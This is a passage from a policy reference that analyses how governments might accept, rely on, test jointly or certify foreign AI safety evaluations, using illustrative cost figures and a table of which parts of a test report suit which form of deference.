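- If there is a hazard, the foreign test misses it with chance *q*.
- The government's own check catches half of the hazards that the foreign test missed.
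- A missed hazard costs 1,000, and a check costs 5 whatever the foreign test found.

On average, a check saves 0.1 × *q* × 0.5 × 1,000, or 50*q*. It is worth doing when 50*q* is more than 5, which means *q* is above 0.1.

| Type of report | Share of reports | *q* | Average saving from a check | Saving minus the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All reports alike** | 100% | 0.05 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
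| **Mixed quality:** careful report | 80% | 0.01 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| **Mixed quality:** poor report | 20% | 0.21 | 10.5 | +5.5 |

If every report has a miss rate *q* of 0.05, the government never gains by checking, so it loses nothing by promising never to check. Suppose instead that four reports in five are good, with a miss rate of 0.01, and one in five is poor, with a miss rate of 0.21. The average miss rate is still 0.05, but the government now gains 5.5 each time it checks a poor report, so the right to check is worth 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 per report.

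The right is worth that much only to a government that can tell poor reports from careful ones. Otherwise, the government must either check every report, losing 2.5 per report on average, or check none, as a binding promise would have required.

Most governments would fall in between. Suppose officials doubt 80% of the poor reports but also 10% of the careful ones. The useful checks add 0.88 per report and the wasted ones subtract 0.36, so the right to check is worth 0.52. If officials instead doubt 25% of the careful reports, the wasted checks subtract 0.90, and the government would do slightly better never to check.

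Unstable test methods favour reliance over recognition, even when foreign tests are good on average, because the right to check a report is more valuable when reports vary more. Medicines regulators try to reduce that variation by assessing an inspectorate before they recognise it. The AI institutes' joint exercises suggest that the variation is still large in AI testing, since prompts, token limits and graders all changed the scores.

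The example also shows that a formal right to decide is worth little to a government that cannot read the report. Such a government might reasonably trade that right for something it can use, such as fast warnings or training for its staff. A more capable government should want at least 1.1 per report in return for the right. Full logs might be worth that much, but they would also help its staff spot poor reports, which would make the right to check more valuable.

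### Accepting the facts and keeping the decision

The EU–US agreement on inspections suggests a middle course: governments could accept what foreign testers observed but draw their own conclusions. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI tests between countries, so the argument for it is again original to this reference.

Two developers have proposed a similar split inside the United States. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI test the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, but leave the release decision to the developer. Anthropic would have independent evaluators publish their findings and a government agency respond to them. One limit it suggests is that the agency could act only on a specific violation, not on its own view of the risk. Examples include an evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe, or lacking the time or access to do the work properly.

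Between countries, a duty to accept facts would spare a government from repeating work whose outcome is hardly in doubt. If the log records that a model broke into a simulated network, a second team has little reason to establish it again. The government would also keep most of the value of its right to check, if it could use the exits without much delay or diplomatic friction. Suppose that these reduce the gain from a check in the illustration by 2. The right is then still worth 0.2 × (5.5 − 2) = 0.7 per report. If they reduce the gain by 5.5, the right is worth nothing.

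An AI agreement would have to define "factual finding", which the EU–US agreement never does. It could define one as a record of what a named version of a model did under stated conditions. That would include "the model solved 73% of the puzzles" but exclude any claim that a model is unable to do something, such as "the model cannot break into a defended network".

Access is the more serious problem. If Canada's institute doubts an American report, it needs the developer to hand over the model, whereas the FDA can send its own inspectors. An agreement would have to oblige the home government to arrange access or run the requested test itself within a fixed time. CAISI and the British institute can't promise this because they test models only with the developer's consent. Until they can, other governments would be agreeing to accept reports without the most important exception, the right to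 check one they doubt.

### Testing together instead of deferring

In a joint test, each government's own staff see how the evidence is produced, so no government has to take a foreign report on trust. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest joint tests of models already on the market, and cite the British institute's work with Japan, Singapore and the United States as precedents. Staff from a weaker institute also learn by taking part, as reviewers in southern Africa do when they assess medicines jointly.

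Joint tests could also help AI institutes prepare for recognition. Institutes can test the same model separately and compare their logs, as they did in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' first pilot. An institute that repeatedly gets the same results as its partners has given better evidence of its competence than a file of training records would.

But joint testing is hardest where a second opinion would be most useful. Thurnherr and colleagues class evaluations that need sensitive information or special access as work best kept separate, because sharing secrets more widely makes a leak more likely. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons often need both. Close allies can sometimes cooperate despite this risk, and the British and American institutes have tested a model together before its release. This depends on the developer's consent and on good relations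 between two governments, so it cannot easily include dozens of countries.

Joint testing also saves less work than deference. If three institutes spend a month testing the same model, they get to know it well, but two other models may go untested. Joint testing makes the most sense for trying out new methods and for occasionally checking whether institutes still agree.

### Certifying regulators instead of accepting tests

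In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would qualify by writing international minimum standards into its law and showing that it can enforce them. In the version they sketch, the country's regulator would license large training runs, the companies behind them and big data centres. Member countries would refuse to import products that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) develops the idea of chip restrictions and proposes that only countries with a certified regime be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

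The certification would do the same job as the EU's and the FDA's assessments of each other, but one body would do it for everyone. If the Network's ten members all assessed each other, they would need 90 assessments, whereas a central body would need ten. A government without testers could also ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, and would then only have to impose the penalties. This addresses the problem of weak regulators better than reliance can.

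Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states could use inspections to learn about their rivals' companies. They argue that leading states have largely shared interests in aviation and nuclear power, but less so in AI. Their main safeguard is to have national regulators inspect the companies and keep trade secrets from the international staff. A leading state might also recommend a safety standard without giving the technical reason for it. They accept that these measures would probably not solve the problem completely.

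The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' aviation safety even though an international organisation already audits it. Trager and colleagues think states with leading AI companies may likewise go on checking for themselves.

The proposal's immediate difficulty is that the United States might not qualify for certification, because federal testing there is still officially voluntary. If the organisation refused to certify it, member countries would have to ban products built on many of the best models. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* beginning with a partial consensus, perhaps among a few major players, whose trade rules would give others a reason to join. That could work if the United States were a founder, but otherwise the founders would mostly be restricting their own supply of AI products.

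### When many governments depend on one evaluator

Every form of deference creates a danger that separate testing avoids. If ten governments use one institute's report and the institute missed a hazard, all ten miss it. There seem to be no measurements of how often AI evaluators make the same mistakes, so the numbers here are also invented.

Suppose a single test misses 5% of hazards. If two institutes test the same model and their errors are independent, both miss a hazard in only 0.25% of cases. But if four of those five percentage points come from a flaw in a method that both institutes use, they both miss about 4% of hazards, and the second test adds very little. A shared flaw also makes a government's own check less useful. In the earlier illustration, the check caught half of what the foreign test had missed. If it used the same flawed method and caught only a fifth, it would save 4.2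 on a poor report, less than the check costs.

Different institutes' evaluations could plausibly share flaws. In the Network's language exercise, an AI grader tended to overlook harmful advice that came after a warning, and every institute that used the same grader would tend to miss the same advice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) cautions that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know. It also suggests that evaluators start by surveying public tests, which saves money and makes results easier to compare but may lead many of them to use the same questions.

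Governments need some common methods so that they can recognise foreign results, and some different ones so that somebody is more likely to notice what the others missed. They could agree on how to record and report a test but deliberately vary the tasks, prompts and graders. OpenAI's blueprint makes a related argument for several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". The argument is sound, though OpenAI has an interest in avoiding a powerful gatekeeper.

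Having several evaluators creates a different problem if a favourable report from any one of them counts everywhere. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. An international agreement could adapt this by rotating the lead institute. It could also require developers to disclose every government test of a model, as the MHRA requires drug companies to disclose refusals elsewhere.

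WHO's advice to rely on the original assessment applies here too, since three favourable reports may all rest on one test.

### Which form fits which part of a report

Developers already divide the assessment of a model into stages. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes one assessment of the model's capabilities and another of the measures that limit its risks, and says outside assessors can support both. A report meant for foreign governments needs a finer division. The table's matching of parts to forms is this reference's own.

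| Part of the report | Form that fits | Exit or condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the model did | Binding acceptance as fact | Refuse if the log is incomplete, does not identify the model version, or shows a fault in the test setup |
| Scores | Binding acceptance as the result of one version under stated settings; reliance for anything wider | Refuse if settings are missing; retest with more effort at any time; acceptance lapses when the model changes |
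| Safeguard tests | Reliance, except that a recorded failure counts as fact | Test again in local languages and on the local product; earlier results lapse when the safeguards change |
| Conclusion about risk | Reliance | None needed, but the government must be able to see the reasoning and question the testers |
| Decision on release or restrictions | Each government decides for itself | None needed, but governments should warn each other before acting, or at once in an emergency |

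The table treats alarming and reassuring results differently because a model's success at a dangerous task proves more than its failure. A government therefore risks little by promising to accept a well-documented success, but would risk more by promising to accept reassuring results. The EU–US agreement makes no such distinction. A duty to accept alarming results also carries some risk, because a government could exaggerate the danger of a rival country's models. The right to refuse an incomplete log protects against that.

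A foreign government should be bound to accept a test score only if the testers also disclose how they got it. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the system tested, the tools it had, the methods and resources testers used to bring out its abilities, and the checks they made on the results. The Network's guidance adds that testers who improve their prompts as they go should document each change, the reason for it and its effect. With all this information, the government can tell whether a score of 73 reflects the model's limits or a failure to bring out its abilities.

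Safeguard tests need more caution because the result depends on the attacker and on the product. If testers fail to get past a model's refusals in two weeks, they have shown only that it can withstand those testers for that long. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, to locate a failure and choose the right remedy. A company may also sell the same model with different filters in two countries, so a foreign test of the product would not describe the local one. Safeguard tests are also outside the scope of the Network's common guidance, so governments do not yet have an agreed method to recognise.

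Under these rules, a government that had received the logs behind the Mythos Preview report would have to accept that the April version completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It would not have to accept 30% as the model's true success rate, or apply that figure to the later version with the same name. It would weigh the institute's view that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, taking into account how well its own companies protect their systems. It would decide for itself whether to issue a warning, restrict the model or do nothing.

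### Where the comparison with medicines fails

The EU–US agreement works partly because each side has something to offer the other. Both have many factories that supply the other side, and inspectors near those factories. Most of the leading AI models come from two countries, so in most agreements on AI testing one side would supply nearly all the test results. The other members of the Network could offer the United States tests in their own languages, specialist skills or access to their markets, but they could not supply as many test results in return.

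Refusing a medicine keeps it out of a country's pharmacies, but banning an AI model gives a country much less protection, because someone abroad can still use the model to attack its computer networks. Trager and colleagues give the examples of propaganda aimed at people in any country and biological agents released far from where they were designed. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, no government can recall it. Governments therefore need foreign test results even for models that nobody has applied to sell in their markets. For this purpose, a fast warning is more useful than a right to skip a test, so the closest parallel in the EU–US agreement is its alert system.

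AI testers also lack a settled rulebook like GMP, and waiting for formal standards may not help much. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that the main international standards bodies typically revise a standard only every five years. It suggests that small groups of like-minded countries are best placed to set testing standards because they can act faster, though other countries may not accept those standards as legitimate. A recognition agreement for AI would have to name a body that can update the methods without renegotiating it.

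The comparison with medicines also overstates the cost of repeating some AI tests. A second factory inspection requires flying another team to the plant for several days. An institute that has access to a model can rerun a sample of automated tests from its own office, often within days, and pay mainly for computing and staff time. Promising never to repeat those tests therefore saves much less than promising never to repeat inspections, and a government that relies on foreign reports can afford to spot-check them.
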